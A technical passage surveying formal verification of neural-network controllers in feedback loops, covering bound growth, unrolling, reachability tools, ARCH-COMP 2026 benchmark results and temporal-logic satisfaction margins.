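The last source of growth remains even if the verifier uses no boxes between steps. Any linear relaxation of a curved or bent function leaves a gap. Suppose this adds an error r to the computed state at every step, and each step multiplies the errors already present by L. The total is r after one step, Lr + r after two, and after T steps

r(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹) = r(Lᵀ − 1)/(L − 1),

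or simply rT if L = 1. For r = 0.001 and T = 50:

| Factor per step, L | Total error after 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 | 45 |

The factor L depends on both the loop and the verifier. In the turning example, the loop itself multiplies errors by 0.85, so they would never add up to more than 0.007. If the verifier draws a box after every step, the factor becomes 1.2, and the same errors add up to 45.

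The error r isn't constant either. Li and colleagues point out that a relaxation's tightness can depend on the range of its inputs. A wide box therefore causes larger errors, which make the next box wider, so a slightly smaller starting set can determine whether a proof works. Suppose each step of a loop shrinks the box's half-width w by 10%, but relaxing a curved term adds 0.1w². If w starts at 0.9, the bounds shrink towards zero. If it starts at 1.1, they grow slowly at first, pass 10 after 26 steps, and exceed 10,000 after 30.

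So can the way a network represents its policy. A ReLU network can compute the policy u = −0.5x from the first example as

u = 0.5 · ReLU(−x) − 0.5 · ReLU(x).

The behaviour is identical, but both neurons are unstable. If x lies between −w and w and both lower lines have slope α, bound propagation through policy and plant together gives

next x ≤ (0.75 − 0.5α)x + 0.25w.

With α = 1 the new half-width is 0.5w, which is exact. With α = 0.5 it is 0.75w, and with α = 0 it stays at w, so the bounds never shrink. Starting from w = 1, the half-widths after ten steps are 0.001, 0.056 and 1, respectively.

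Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, found a similar effect in trained networks. They trained two policies to steer a simple vehicle and gave one a much stronger penalty for loose bounds. Sampled runs of the two policies looked almost the same, but the computed reachable sets were much tighter for the policy with the stronger penalty.

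### One step T times, or T steps at once

*Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) uses "concrete" for drawing a new box after each step and "symbolic" for unrolling T steps into one graph. *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab, 2022) uses "recursive" and "one-shot" for the same two methods. The choice between the two methods also arises in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022), which works backwards from a target set to the states that can lead to it.

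In the turning example, unrolling removes the wrapping. Back-substitution multiplies the matrices, with their minus signs, before it takes any absolute values. After 20 steps the two half-widths are 2.9ε and 2.6ε, the smallest possible, instead of 93ε.

| Source of growth | Policy and plant separately, step by step | Policy and plant together, step by step | T steps in one graph |
|---|---|---|---|
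| Lost link between state and action | remains | removed, apart from relaxation error | removed, apart from relaxation error |
| Wrapping | remains | remains | removed |
| Relaxation error | remains | remains | remains, but is often smaller |

The last column is for backward linear bounds. With plain intervals, unrolling changes nothing, because interval propagation already puts a box around every layer.

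Chen and colleagues prove that unrolling never gives looser bounds than bounding one step at a time for a large group of methods, including backward linear bounds, linear programming and exact mixed-integer programming. These methods describe each operation by its own constraints and look for the worst case that satisfies all of them. Any solution of the unrolled problem also satisfies the step-by-step constraints, but the reverse is false because a box between steps allows states that don't belong to any run from the starting set. The step-by-step worst case is therefore at least as bad as the unrolled one.

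The proof doesn't cover forward linear bounds, and Chen and colleagues found a counterexample in a network that imitates a two-dimensional oscillator. After only two steps, unrolling gave looser forward bounds than bounding one step at a time.

They also tested both approaches on a network that simulates a cart balancing a pole, with 0.05 s per step. With linear programming, the step-by-step boxes quickly became too loose, and the researchers plotted only 8 of them, while the unrolled bounds were still informative after 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds. In a second version, with disturbances and a separate policy network, they used backward linear bounds. Unrolling again gave tighter bounds, but the bounds from both approaches became too loose after 3 steps. Removing the boxes helps little if the relaxation error is large.

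The bounds also depend on how the ranges of the hidden neurons are computed. Xie and Alanwar tested two linear methods on their LSTMs and GRUs, for changes to a token 64 positions back. The method that took its hidden ranges from intervals certified nothing, and neither did intervals alone. The other method, full CROWN, certified changes at least a tenth as large as those it certified for a neighbouring token, on every review they tried, but it took nearly three minutes per bound.

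### How the cost grows with the horizon

Bounding T steps separately takes T times the work of bounding one. With full CROWN, the work grows with the square of the number of layers, so bounding an unrolled graph of T steps takes about T² times the work of one step. At T = 50, unrolling takes about 50 times as much work as bounding the steps separately.

Unrolling slows other methods more. In Chen and colleagues' cart-pole test, linear programming over 8 steps took 3.1 seconds step by step and 161.3 seconds unrolled. *TTT* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2024) explains that exact methods can become exponentially slower. If each step has 10 unstable neurons, it has at most 1,024 combinations of on and off. Ten separate steps have at most about 10,000 combinations in total, but ten unrolled steps have up to 2¹⁰⁰, which is more than 10³⁰. Typical cases are much easier than this worst case.

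Unrolling a few steps at a time is often enough. In the turning example, two steps turn the state by exactly 90 degrees, which maps boxes to boxes, so a new box after every second step loses nothing. Few real loops have an interval that loses nothing, and the best interval depends on the loop and the time available. Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) combined long unrolled jumps with single steps in *OVERT* and chose the lengths by hand. Sidrane and Tumova automate the choice with an algorithm that unrolls one step from the starting set, then two, then three, until it estimates that going further would exceed the time limit. It then covers the rest of the horizon in jumps of the length it has reached. Starting this way also keeps the early sets tight, which matters because early errors have the most time to grow. On loops with a pendulum, a car and an oscillating mass, the algorithm reached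 about the same accuracy as the hand-chosen lengths in 20 to 70% less time.

Full unrolling can still work over long horizons if each step adds little error. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) study planners with millions of parameters, which no verifier can unroll. They train a single small network, with at most 100 neurons, to keep the robot close to whatever planned path it receives, and verify the network for one fixed path at a time. The unrolled graph contains only this network and the robot's equations, and auto_LiRPA can bound runs hundreds of steps long.

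## Computing reachable sets for a network in a feedback loop

auto_LiRPA can already follow a closed loop from box to box, as Li and colleagues explain in their tutorial. Dedicated tools try to improve on this by storing the reachable set in shapes that lose less than a box. Many of them also handle continuous time, in which the car keeps moving between decisions while the last command stays in force.

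A small loop is enough to compare the shapes. The state x starts between −1 and 1, and

u = −ReLU(x), next x = x + u.

A positive x moves to zero and a negative x stays where it is, so the next x lies between −1 and 0. If we first bound the action between −1 and 0 and then add that range to the range of x, we get a wider range, from −2 to 1.

### Taylor models with CROWN bounds

A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that covers the error. It suits plants in continuous time. If x starts at s, between −1 and 1, and its rate of change is −x, then after t seconds

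x = s(1 − t + t²/2), with an error of at most t³/6.

Over 0.1 s the error is at most 0.00017. The formula covers every moment in that interval and preserves the dependence of the current state on the starting state.

The network is harder to handle this way. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) explains that pushing linear Taylor models through a network amounts to forward bound propagation. Higher-order Taylor models often take too much computation. CROWN's backward pass is usually tighter, but it produces two lines with different slopes, while a Taylor model needs one polynomial and one interval. The paper therefore forces both lines to have the same slope. In the small loop,

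0.5x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5,

which is the same as ReLU(x) = 0.5x + 0.25 ± 0.25. The next x is then 0.5x − 0.25 ± 0.25, which lies between −1 and 0.5. With separate slopes the upper limit would be 0, so the shared slope loses some precision. In return, the result can go straight into the plant's equations for the next step.

CROWN-Reach comes from the University of Illinois group behind α,β-CROWN. It bounds the network with CROWN or α-CROWN and the plant with Flow*, an established library for Taylor models. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the starting set into smaller boxes and processes them in parallel. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant, but it bounds the network with zonotopes.

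### Zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes

A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a factor that can take any value between −1 and 1. In the turning loop of the previous section, the starting square is h₁ = a, h₂ = b, with factors a and b. One step later,

h₁ = 0.6a + 0.6b, h₂ = 0.6b − 0.6a.

This describes the diamond exactly. Any linear step turns a zonotope into another zonotope, so the wrapping effect does not arise.

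Curved functions still cause errors, because a zonotope can only enclose a curve such as the parabola (a, a²) in a wider region. A polynomial zonotope also allows products and powers of the factors, so it can represent the parabola exactly. CORA, a reachability tool from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes for these loops. Its method paper, *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022), argues that a network's outputs often form shapes too complex for convex sets to enclose tightly.

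A quadratic also follows a ReLU more closely than a straight line does. For x between −1 and 1,

ReLU(x) = 0.5x + 0.5x² + 0.0625 ± 0.0625,

so the error is a quarter of that of the linear formula.

| Enclosure of the policy | Range of the next x |
|---|---|
| Interval, bounded separately from the plant | −2 to 1 |
| Linear with a shared slope | −1 to 0.5 |
| Quadratic | −1.125 to 0.125 |
| True range | −1 to 0 |

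The quadratic gives the narrowest range, although its lower limit is slightly worse than the linear one. It also takes more computation. Multiplying polynomials adds terms, so the tool has to simplify the set regularly, and each simplification can add error.

Sigmoids and fractions are not polynomials, so a tool must replace them with a polynomial and an error interval. The usual choice is a Taylor expansion around the centre of the set, which can fail badly if the set is wide. An example is

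1/(1 + 25x²) = 1 − 25x² + 625x⁴ − …

At x = 0.1, each term of the Taylor series is a quarter the size of the one before, but at x = 1 it is 25 times as large. Beyond x = 0.2, adding terms makes the approximation worse. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) instead uses Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the function over the whole interval rather than around one point. With degree-10 polynomials between −1 and 1, the Taylor enclosure is 30 million times as wide as this function's true range, while the Chebyshev enclosure is 1.3 times as wide.

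The same problem affects controllers that use a sigmoid to switch smoothly between two modes. If the sigmoid is σ(x/τ), a Taylor expansion at the switching point converges only within a distance of πτ, which is 0.31 for τ = 0.1. In Xie and Alanwar's tests, some properties changed from unknown to proved when Chebyshev polynomials replaced Taylor expansions. The two versions gave identical results for polynomial plants.

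### Simulating the limits

immrax, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, treats the lower and upper limits of the state as the variables of a new system with twice as many variables and no uncertainty. A single simulation of that system then gives a box for every moment.

Suppose x₁ changes at the rate −x₁ + 0.5x₂ and x₂ at the rate −x₂ + 0.5x₁, and both lie between −w and w. A run can leave this box only through a side. On the side where x₁ = w, the rate of x₁ is at most −w + 0.5w = −0.5w, so w can shrink at a rate of 0.5w and the box will still contain the run. The same holds for the other three sides.

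If the rates are −0.2x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − 0.2x₂, every run spirals inwards, but the computed bound on the width w grows at the rate 0.8w, again because of wrapping. A newer method in immrax therefore uses polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides, and moves the sides according to the loop linearised around one central run. Both methods use CROWN to bound the network.

### Mixed-integer programs

OVERT encloses a curved function of one variable between two chains of straight segments, and places the joints so that the area between chain and curve is as small as possible. A solver then has to know which segment applies. A mixed-integer program handles this with variables that must be either 0 or 1. The same trick encodes a ReLU exactly. If its input x lies between l and u, where l < 0 < u, its output y satisfies

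y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ uz, y ≤ x − l(1 − z), with z = 0 or 1.

If z = 0, the only possible output is y = 0, and if z = 1, it is y = x. In the small loop, the largest possible next value of x under these constraints is exactly 0.

OVERTVerify encodes both the plant and the network this way, then minimises and maximises each state variable. Many plants contain functions of several variables, such as speed · cos(heading). OVERTVerify turns the multiplication into extra constraints. OvertPoly, which *Polyhedral Enclosures* introduced, instead bounds the whole function on a grid of points and interpolates between them. On the unicycle problem below, in which a simple car has to drive to a goal, OvertPoly took 66 minutes and OVERTVerify took four and a half hours. Both tools accept only networks with ReLU or other piecewise-linear activation functions.

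A hybrid zonotope stores the 0-or-1 choices in the set itself, as factors that can only be −1 or 1. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses hybrid zonotopes to compute exact reachable sets for feedback loops containing ReLU networks with memory. Each unstable neuron adds one such factor. The user can limit the number of factors, in which case the method treats the neurons with the largest triangles exactly and applies the usual triangle relaxation to the rest. If a neuron's input ranges from l to u, its triangle has area |l|u/2. A neuron with a range of −1 to 1 has an area of 0.5, so it takes priority over one with a range of −0.1 to 1, whose area is 0.05.

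Another way to reduce the work is to compute sets from both ends of the horizon. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward sets with backward ones, which improved performance in its experiments.

### Branch and bound over the whole loop

Bound propagation with branch and bound handles much larger networks than mixed-integer programs do. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) applies this method to a graph of the entire closed loop, with a tool called CLIPPER.

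In this graph, the state at each step is the input to both the network and the plant's nonlinear functions. A final linear layer combines their outputs and any disturbance into the next state. Chaining T copies of this structure covers the horizon of T steps.

The plant's functions have grid bounds like OvertPoly's, but bound propagation needs a single linear upper bound and a single linear lower bound for each function. For each bound, CLIPPER picks a slope and then shifts the line until it lies on or above every upper grid value, or on or below every lower one. For x² between 0 and 2, with grid points at 0, 1 and 2, the upper values are 0, 1 and 4, and the lowest line of slope 2 that lies on or above them all is 2x. Any slope gives a sound bound after the shift, so CLIPPER can optimise the slopes by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does.

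CLIPPER can split a problem in two ways:

- It can split a state variable at any time step, for example into "speed at step 15 is at most 20" and "at least 20". At step 0 this is ordinary input splitting. Splits at later steps have no counterpart in the verification of a single network. They tighten every function that uses the variable at that step. In the example, splitting at x = 1 replaces the line 2x with x on the left and 3x − 2 on the right.
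- It can split a neuron's input range, as verifiers for single networks do.

CLIPPER computes how strongly the final bound depends on each node and splits the node that affects it most. After a split in the middle of the horizon, it recomputes the ranges for the remaining steps separately for each part.

Akinwande and colleagues tested six tools on 12 discrete-time problems from the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, the annual competition for closed-loop verifiers. Four of the properties were false, and for those a tool received credit if it computed the reachable sets.

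| Tool | True properties proved (of 8) | Sets computed for false properties (of 4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| CORA | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| immrax | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| OvertPoly | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| OVERTVerify | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| CROWN-Reach | 1 | 3 | 4 |

CLIPPER therefore proved only one more problem than CORA did, the attitude control of a rigid body. CORA computed the tightest final set on six problems and CLIPPER on two. CLIPPER was the fastest on most of the problems it solved, but it took 79 seconds on the unicycle, where CORA took 13.

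The experiments compared splitting at later steps with splitting only the starting set, using 96 parts in both cases. On the unicycle, splitting at later steps made the final set 1.4 times smaller in volume and took 25% longer to compute. On attitude control, it made the set 1.7 times smaller and took 15% longer.

CLIPPER never split a neuron on any of these problems. Most of the error came from the plant, and only seven of the 500 neurons in the unicycle's network were unstable in the first pass. The experiments therefore don't show whether splitting states and neurons together works better than splitting states alone.

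The main limitation Akinwande and colleagues name is that CLIPPER reports every reachable set as a box. On the unicycle and a robot navigation task, the set turns as the vehicle changes direction, and they think this is why CORA did better there.

### ARCH-COMP 2026

The competition uses continuous time for nearly all problems. In 2026, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach took part. There were 12 benchmarks, some with several variants. All tools ran on the same server, and the organisers do not rank them. The controllers are far smaller than the largest networks in VNN-COMP, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

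The table shows the results Sasaki and colleagues report, except those for aircraft collision avoidance. Each number is how many seconds a proof took, and a dash means the tool's table lists no result.

| Problem | State variables | Decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Cart with rotating weight, stay in box | 4 | 20 | 9.0 | 2.9 | – | 66 |
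| Same cart, reach goal (sigmoid) | 4 | 10 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| Same cart, reach goal (tanh) | 4 | 10 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | – | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | 4.1 | 0.6 | violated | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 4 | 20 | unknown | 67 | – | 825 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | 4 | 20 | violated | violated | – | violated |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | violated | violated | – | violated |
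| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | unclear | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | – | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | unknown | – | – | unknown |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 30 | 412 | 135 | – | – |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 33 | 7.6 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 500 | 227, smaller start | unknown | – | – |

The "more robust" double-pendulum controller fails only because its test is stricter. All four state variables have to stay between −1.5 and 1.5, while the other controller has to keep them between −1.7 and 2.

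In the collision-avoidance benchmark, a network advises a pilot once a second, and the pilot can respond with several accelerations. The property should hold for every choice, but the tools checked it only under two fixed rules, in which the pilot always picks the middle acceleration or always picks the worst one. They proved the property under both rules for the slowest of the four initial descent rates. For the next slowest, it held with the middle acceleration and failed with the worst. It failed under both rules for the other two. The full property is therefore false for three of the four rates, since the pilot may pick the worst acceleration.

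#### The quadrotor

A quadrotor has to rise to an altitude of about 1 and stay there. Six of its 12 state variables start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. CORA proved the property in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 boxes and needed 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting range of −0.004 to 0.004, a hundredth as wide for each of the six variables. Covering the original set would take 100⁶, or a trillion, boxes of that size.

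#### The cart and pole

The cart-pole task has the longest horizon, with 50 decisions per second for 10 seconds. During the last two seconds, the cart's position, the pole's angle and the angle's rate of change must all stay within 0.001 of zero. CORA proved this for a starting set with 40% of the original width in each of the four dimensions, or 2.6% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make the bounds looser.

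#### Spacecraft docking

No tool has solved this benchmark. Its plant is linear, but the speed limit depends on the distance from the other spacecraft:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 · distance.

Sasaki and colleagues blame this nonlinear specification. The starting set also includes speeds close to the limit. At its nearest corner, where the distance is 99 metres, the spacecraft can already be moving at 0.396 metres per second, and the limit is 0.403. JuliaReach proved the property with the starting velocities halved. The initial speed is then at most 0.198, which is below the limit at any distance. The specification is probably not the only obstacle, because CORA's reachable set "explodes over time" even though its simulations look stable.

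#### Navigation with two controllers

In the navigation benchmark, the choice of controller made more difference than the choice of verification tool. The benchmark uses the same robot, obstacle and goal for two neural network controllers of the same size, an ordinary one trained on single points and a robust one trained on whole sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds for the ordinary controller, with repeated splitting, and 2.3 seconds for the robust one. CROWN-Reach used 640 boxes for the ordinary controller and 25 for the robust one. JuliaReach could verify only the robust controller.

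#### Little change from 2025

The benchmarks and the server were the same as in 2025, and the four tools proved and disproved essentially the same properties. The main change was in speed. JuliaReach's time fell from 40 minutes to 14 for the double pendulum, and from 232 seconds to 66 for checking that the cart stays in its box. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) includes a fifth tool, NNV, which did not take part in 2026.

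### Why CROWN-Reach does well in one comparison and badly in the other

CROWN-Reach settled 21 of the 22 cases it reported in the competition, but proved only one of eight properties in the CLIPPER paper. It failed there even on cruise control, which took it 2.9 seconds in the competition.

The CLIPPER paper uses discrete time. CORA and immrax have discrete-time modes, but CROWN-Reach does not, so Akinwande and colleagues replaced its continuous-time calculation with their own discrete step. They kept the settings its developers had chosen for continuous time. The paper's result for CROWN-Reach is therefore mainly evidence about this adapted version. The competition results are better evidence about the original, because its developers ran it on the kind of problem they designed it for.

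Discretizing the problems can also change whether a property holds. The discrete versions use Euler's method, which multiplies each rate of change by the step length and adds the result to the state. Sampled runs show that the single pendulum violates its property in the Euler version, although three tools proved that the property holds in continuous time.

The cart with the rotating weight shows how large the difference can be. Apart from a push of at most 0.1, its position x₁ and speed x₂ follow an ordinary oscillation, with rates x₂ and −x₁. The real motion keeps its size. An Euler step of 1 second gives

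next x₁ = x₁ + x₂, next x₂ = x₂ − x₁,

which is the turning loop without its factor of 0.6, and it grows by 41% per step. From every starting state in the benchmark, x₁ falls below −2.3 at step 3, whatever the network does, and so leaves the safe box from −2 to 2. Yet Akinwande and colleagues list a step of 1 second and count this property as proved by five tools. Either the experiments used a shorter step than the paper lists, or this entry is wrong.

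A discrete certificate also does not cover what happens between steps. Xie and Alanwar explain that, to extend one to continuous time, a verifier has to add a bound on the difference between the discrete step and the real motion, and then enclose the states between steps. Their discrete plants use a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, whose error per step is of order h⁵ for a step of length h. Euler's method would need a much larger correction because its error per step is of order h².

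### Sampled and continuous control

The single pendulum's angle starts between 1 and 1.175 and must stay between 0 and 1 throughout the period from 0.5 to 1 second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved this property for a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. immrax only supports controllers that react continuously, and the property is false for such a controller. In a simulation from the upper corner of the starting set, the angle is still outside the safe range after 0.5 seconds.

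A simpler loop shows how holding a command can help. Suppose x starts at 1 and changes at rate u, and the controller sets u = −2x. If the controller updates u continuously, x falls to 0.37 after 0.5 seconds. If it updates u every 0.25 seconds, x halves in each interval and reaches 0.25, because u stays constant between updates instead of weakening as x falls. If x has to be below 0.3 by then, only the sampled controller passes. The same effect may explain the pendulum result.

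Each verdict is correct for the loop it describes. Most digital controllers sample, so a certificate that assumes continuous feedback doesn't apply to them. immrax's fast times in the table have the same limitation. Its result for attitude control is unclear because the report's table lists the property as violated, while the text describes it as verified.

### Choosing a method

Several tools work for small problems, and speed is rarely an issue. With up to four uncertain state variables and about 50 decisions, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach can usually split the starting set until the bounds are tight enough. It also makes sense to simulate some runs first, as CORA does.

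Splitting requires much more computation when there are more state variables. CORA, which keeps more of the set's shape, does better on the quadrotor. Akinwande and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from their discrete-time tests, where CORA failed on attitude control, with six variables, and on the airplane, with 12. They attribute these failures to how CORA's computation grows with the number of variables. But in the competition CORA verified attitude control in 5 seconds and the quadrotor in 33, so the number of variables can't be the whole explanation.

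The shape of the sets matters more over a long horizon. Boxes are a poor choice if the system rotates the state, and Chebyshev polynomials are worth trying when the sets are wide and the sigmoids are steep. In the competition, only CORA had any success over hundreds of decisions, verifying part of the starting set for the cart and pole. Covering the full starting set with pieces no larger than that part would take 81 pieces, three along each of the four dimensions. At 227 seconds each, verifying them all would take about five hours, if the pieces near the edge are no harder.

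Network size matters less in these benchmarks because all the controllers are small. Mixed-integer programs are an option if the network uses ReLU and has few unstable neurons. For larger networks, bound propagation on a graphics card is the natural choice, but there is still little evidence for it in closed loops. Akinwande and colleagues tried CLIPPER on an emergency braking system that uses camera images, which a second network generates. An earlier method had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these and left 2,752 undecided. Some of the 1,116 were settled by a simple calculation of braking distance that doesn't involve the network.

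## Checking formulas with always, eventually and until

The tools in the previous section compare reachable sets with a bad set and a goal. To check a richer formula, a verifier can turn it into a single number, the satisfaction margin, and compute its lower bound over all starting states. If the bound is positive, every run satisfies the formula. This works only for formulas with a time limit, so full linear temporal logic, which has none, needs other methods.

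### Calculating the satisfaction margin

A basic statement has the form μ(x) ≥ 0, such as gap − (10 + 1.4 · v) ≥ 0, and its margin at step k is μ(xₖ). The function μ is usually linear, although it can be nonlinear, as in the docking benchmark. The margin ρ(φ, k) of a longer formula follows from the margins of its parts, by rules that Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, give as follows:

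- φ and ψ: the smaller of ρ(φ, k) and ρ(ψ, k).
- φ or ψ: the larger of the two.
- □[a,b] φ: the minimum of ρ(φ, k′) over all steps k′ from k + a to k + b.
- ◇[a,b] φ: the maximum over the same steps.
- φ U[a,b] ψ: for each k′ from k + a to k + b, take the smallest of ρ(ψ, k′) and all the margins of φ from step k to step k′ − 1. The result is the maximum of these numbers.

"Not" changes the sign of a margin, and "φ → ψ" means "not φ, or ψ".

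Suppose a robot's run has these margins:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of the obstacle | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| In the goal | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

"Always clear" has a margin of −0.2, so the run violates it. "Eventually in the goal" has a margin of 0.3, so the run satisfies it. For "clear until in the goal", the three possible arrival steps give −0.5, −0.1 and 0.1, and the margin is the largest of these, 0.1. The run satisfies this formula because the robot only has to be clear before it arrives.

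### "Always" splits into separate checks, "eventually" does not

Let fₖ(x) be the margin at step k of a run that starts in x. For "always", the verifier needs the worst case of a minimum, and

min over x of (min over k of fₖ(x)) = min over k of (min over x of fₖ(x)).

For an "always" property, the worst case is the smallest entry in a table with a row for every start and a column for every step, and it is the same whether we search by rows or by columns. A property of 50 steps can therefore be split into 50 separate problems with no loss, and the verifier can use different slopes and splits for each.

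For "eventually", there is only an inequality:

min over x of (max over k of fₖ(x)) ≥ max over k of (min over x of fₖ(x)).

The inequality holds because the largest margin of a run is at least its margin at any given step, which is at least the worst case for that step. The right-hand side is therefore a sound lower bound, but it can be too low because different steps can have different worst starts.

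For example, let x lie between −1 and 1, and let the margins at two steps be x and 0.5 − x. Their worst cases are −1 and −0.5, so bounding them separately proves only that the larger margin is at least −0.5. But the first margin is −1 only at x = −1, where the second is 1.5. The larger margin is smallest at x = 0.25, where both equal 0.25, so every run satisfies the formula with a margin of at least 0.25.

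Separate bounds are still popular because they need little computation. *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions* (Baird, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) replaces each margin with a range and applies the minimum and maximum to both ends. The paper proves that the true margin always lies in the resulting range. The range is exact if the formula has no "not" and every basic margin increases with the signal, because all margins then have their worst case at the same corner.

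They tested this on a mass that had to leave a band of positions and return to it. The range was exact at 107 of 119 time steps and at most 10% too wide at 116. Computing it took 1.4 milliseconds per step, compared with 15 for an exact mixed-integer program. The disturbances were at most 0.001, which probably helped. If the ranges at two steps don't overlap, the same step always has the larger margin, so taking the maximum loses no precision. In the example above, the ranges are −1 to 1 and −0.5 to 1.5, which overlap a great deal.

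### Weighting the steps

A maximum is never smaller than a weighted average of the same numbers. If the first step has weight λ and the second 1 − λ, the average in the example is

λx + (1 − λ)(0.5 − x) = (2λ − 1)x + 0.5(1 − λ),

and its smallest value for x between −1 and 1 is 0.5(1 − λ) − |2λ − 1|.

| Weight λ on the first step | Margin proved |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.25 | −0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
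| 0.75 | −0.375 |
| 1 | −1 |

When the weights are equal, x cancels and the bound is exact. This requires writing both margins in terms of the same starting state, which is possible with linear bounds but not with plain intervals.

Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, use such weights for a problem that has nothing to do with time. An attacker adds the same perturbation δ to several images, and the verifier has to prove that no δ fools the classifier on all of them. At least one image must keep a positive margin, just as "eventually" requires at least one step to have one. If the linear lower bound for image i is aᵢ + Lᵢ · δ, and each coordinate of δ is at most ε in size, the weighted bound is

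Σᵢ λᵢaᵢ − ε Σⱼ |Σᵢ λᵢLᵢⱼ|.

The verifier can optimise the weights λ and the slopes α together by gradient steps. The best result is never worse than bounding each image separately, because putting all the weight on one image gives that image's own bound.

Banerjee and Singh compared the two approaches on pairs of images with four classifiers. Joint optimisation succeeded in all four cases and separate bounds in none. Optimising the slopes separately and then choosing the best weights also failed every time. In one case, this raised the bound from −0.2 to −0.05, which is still too low for a proof. The slopes that are best for each margin alone are evidently not the best for their average.

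It may seem surprising that one set of weights can be enough for every start. For linear margins, this follows from the minimax theorem:

min over x of (max over λ of Σₖ λₖfₖ(x)) = max over λ of (min over x of Σₖ λₖfₖ(x)).

On the left, we choose the weights after learning x, so we can put all the weight on the largest margin, and the result is the true worst case. On the right, we choose the weights before learning x, as a verifier must. By the theorem, the two sides are equal if the set of starts is a box and the margins are linear, or at least convex, in x.

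Once the margins bend downwards, the guarantee fails. Take

f₁(x) = 1 − 3 ReLU(x), f₂(x) = 1 − 3 ReLU(−x).

For every x, at least one of the two margins is 1, so the true worst case is 1. At x = 1, f₁ is −2 and f₂ is 1, and at x = −1 the values are swapped. Equal weights give −0.5 at both ends, and any other weights give less at one of them, so the best bound from fixed weights is −0.5, even though both margins are exact. Splitting at x = 0 fixes this, because the verifier can put all the weight on f₂ for positive x and on f₁ for negative x. Branch and bound should therefore optimise the weights separately for each branch.

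### One arrival time for all runs

The same problem appears when a policy has to reach a goal G. These two statements differ only in their order:

- For every start x₀, there is a step k with xₖ ∈ G.
- There is a step k with xₖ ∈ G for every start x₀.

"Eventually" means that every run reaches the goal at some step, which can differ between runs, but tools usually prove the stronger claim that all runs are in the goal at the same step. For example, Akinwande and colleagues define reaching the goal separately for each run, but CLIPPER checks for a single step at which the whole enclosure is inside the goal.

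Often there is a single time step at which every run satisfies the condition. Lercher and Althoff, in *Using Four-Valued Signal Temporal Logic for Incremental Verification of Hybrid Systems*, give the example of a number x that starts between −0.5 and 0.5, rises by between 0.9 and 1.1 per second, and has to exceed 1 at some time within 5 seconds. The run that starts lowest and rises slowest is at −0.5 + 0.9t after t seconds. It exceeds 1 after about 1.67 seconds, and by then every other run has too.

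It is harder to certify that runs eventually reach a goal if they then leave it. Suppose cars start between 0 and 3 and move at speed 1, and the goal is the stretch from 4 to 5. Every car is in the goal at some time within 4 seconds. But the cars always occupy a stretch 3 units long, so even the exact reachable set never fits inside the goal, which is 1 unit long. Taking a weighted average of the margins over time doesn't help either, because the margin for being between two limits is concave. The best fixed weights over all times up to 5 seconds give a lower bound of only −1, although every car reaches the middle of the goal, where the margin is 0.5.

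Splitting the starting set into four pieces of length 0.75 helps, because each piece fits inside the goal, though at a different time. If the speed could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, even cars with the same start would arrive at different times, so the verifier would have to split the speed range as well.

Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues, in *STL Model Checking of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, show how much a verifier can conclude from reachable sets alone. A sequence of reachable sets contains the real runs, but also any path that jumps from a state in one set to an unrelated state in the next. If each set contains a state outside the goal, some such path never enters the goal. A tool that keeps only the sets can't exclude that path, so it can prove "eventually" over separate time steps only by finding a single step at which the whole set is inside the goal. To prove more, it has to track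 how later states depend on the starting state, or split the set of starting states.

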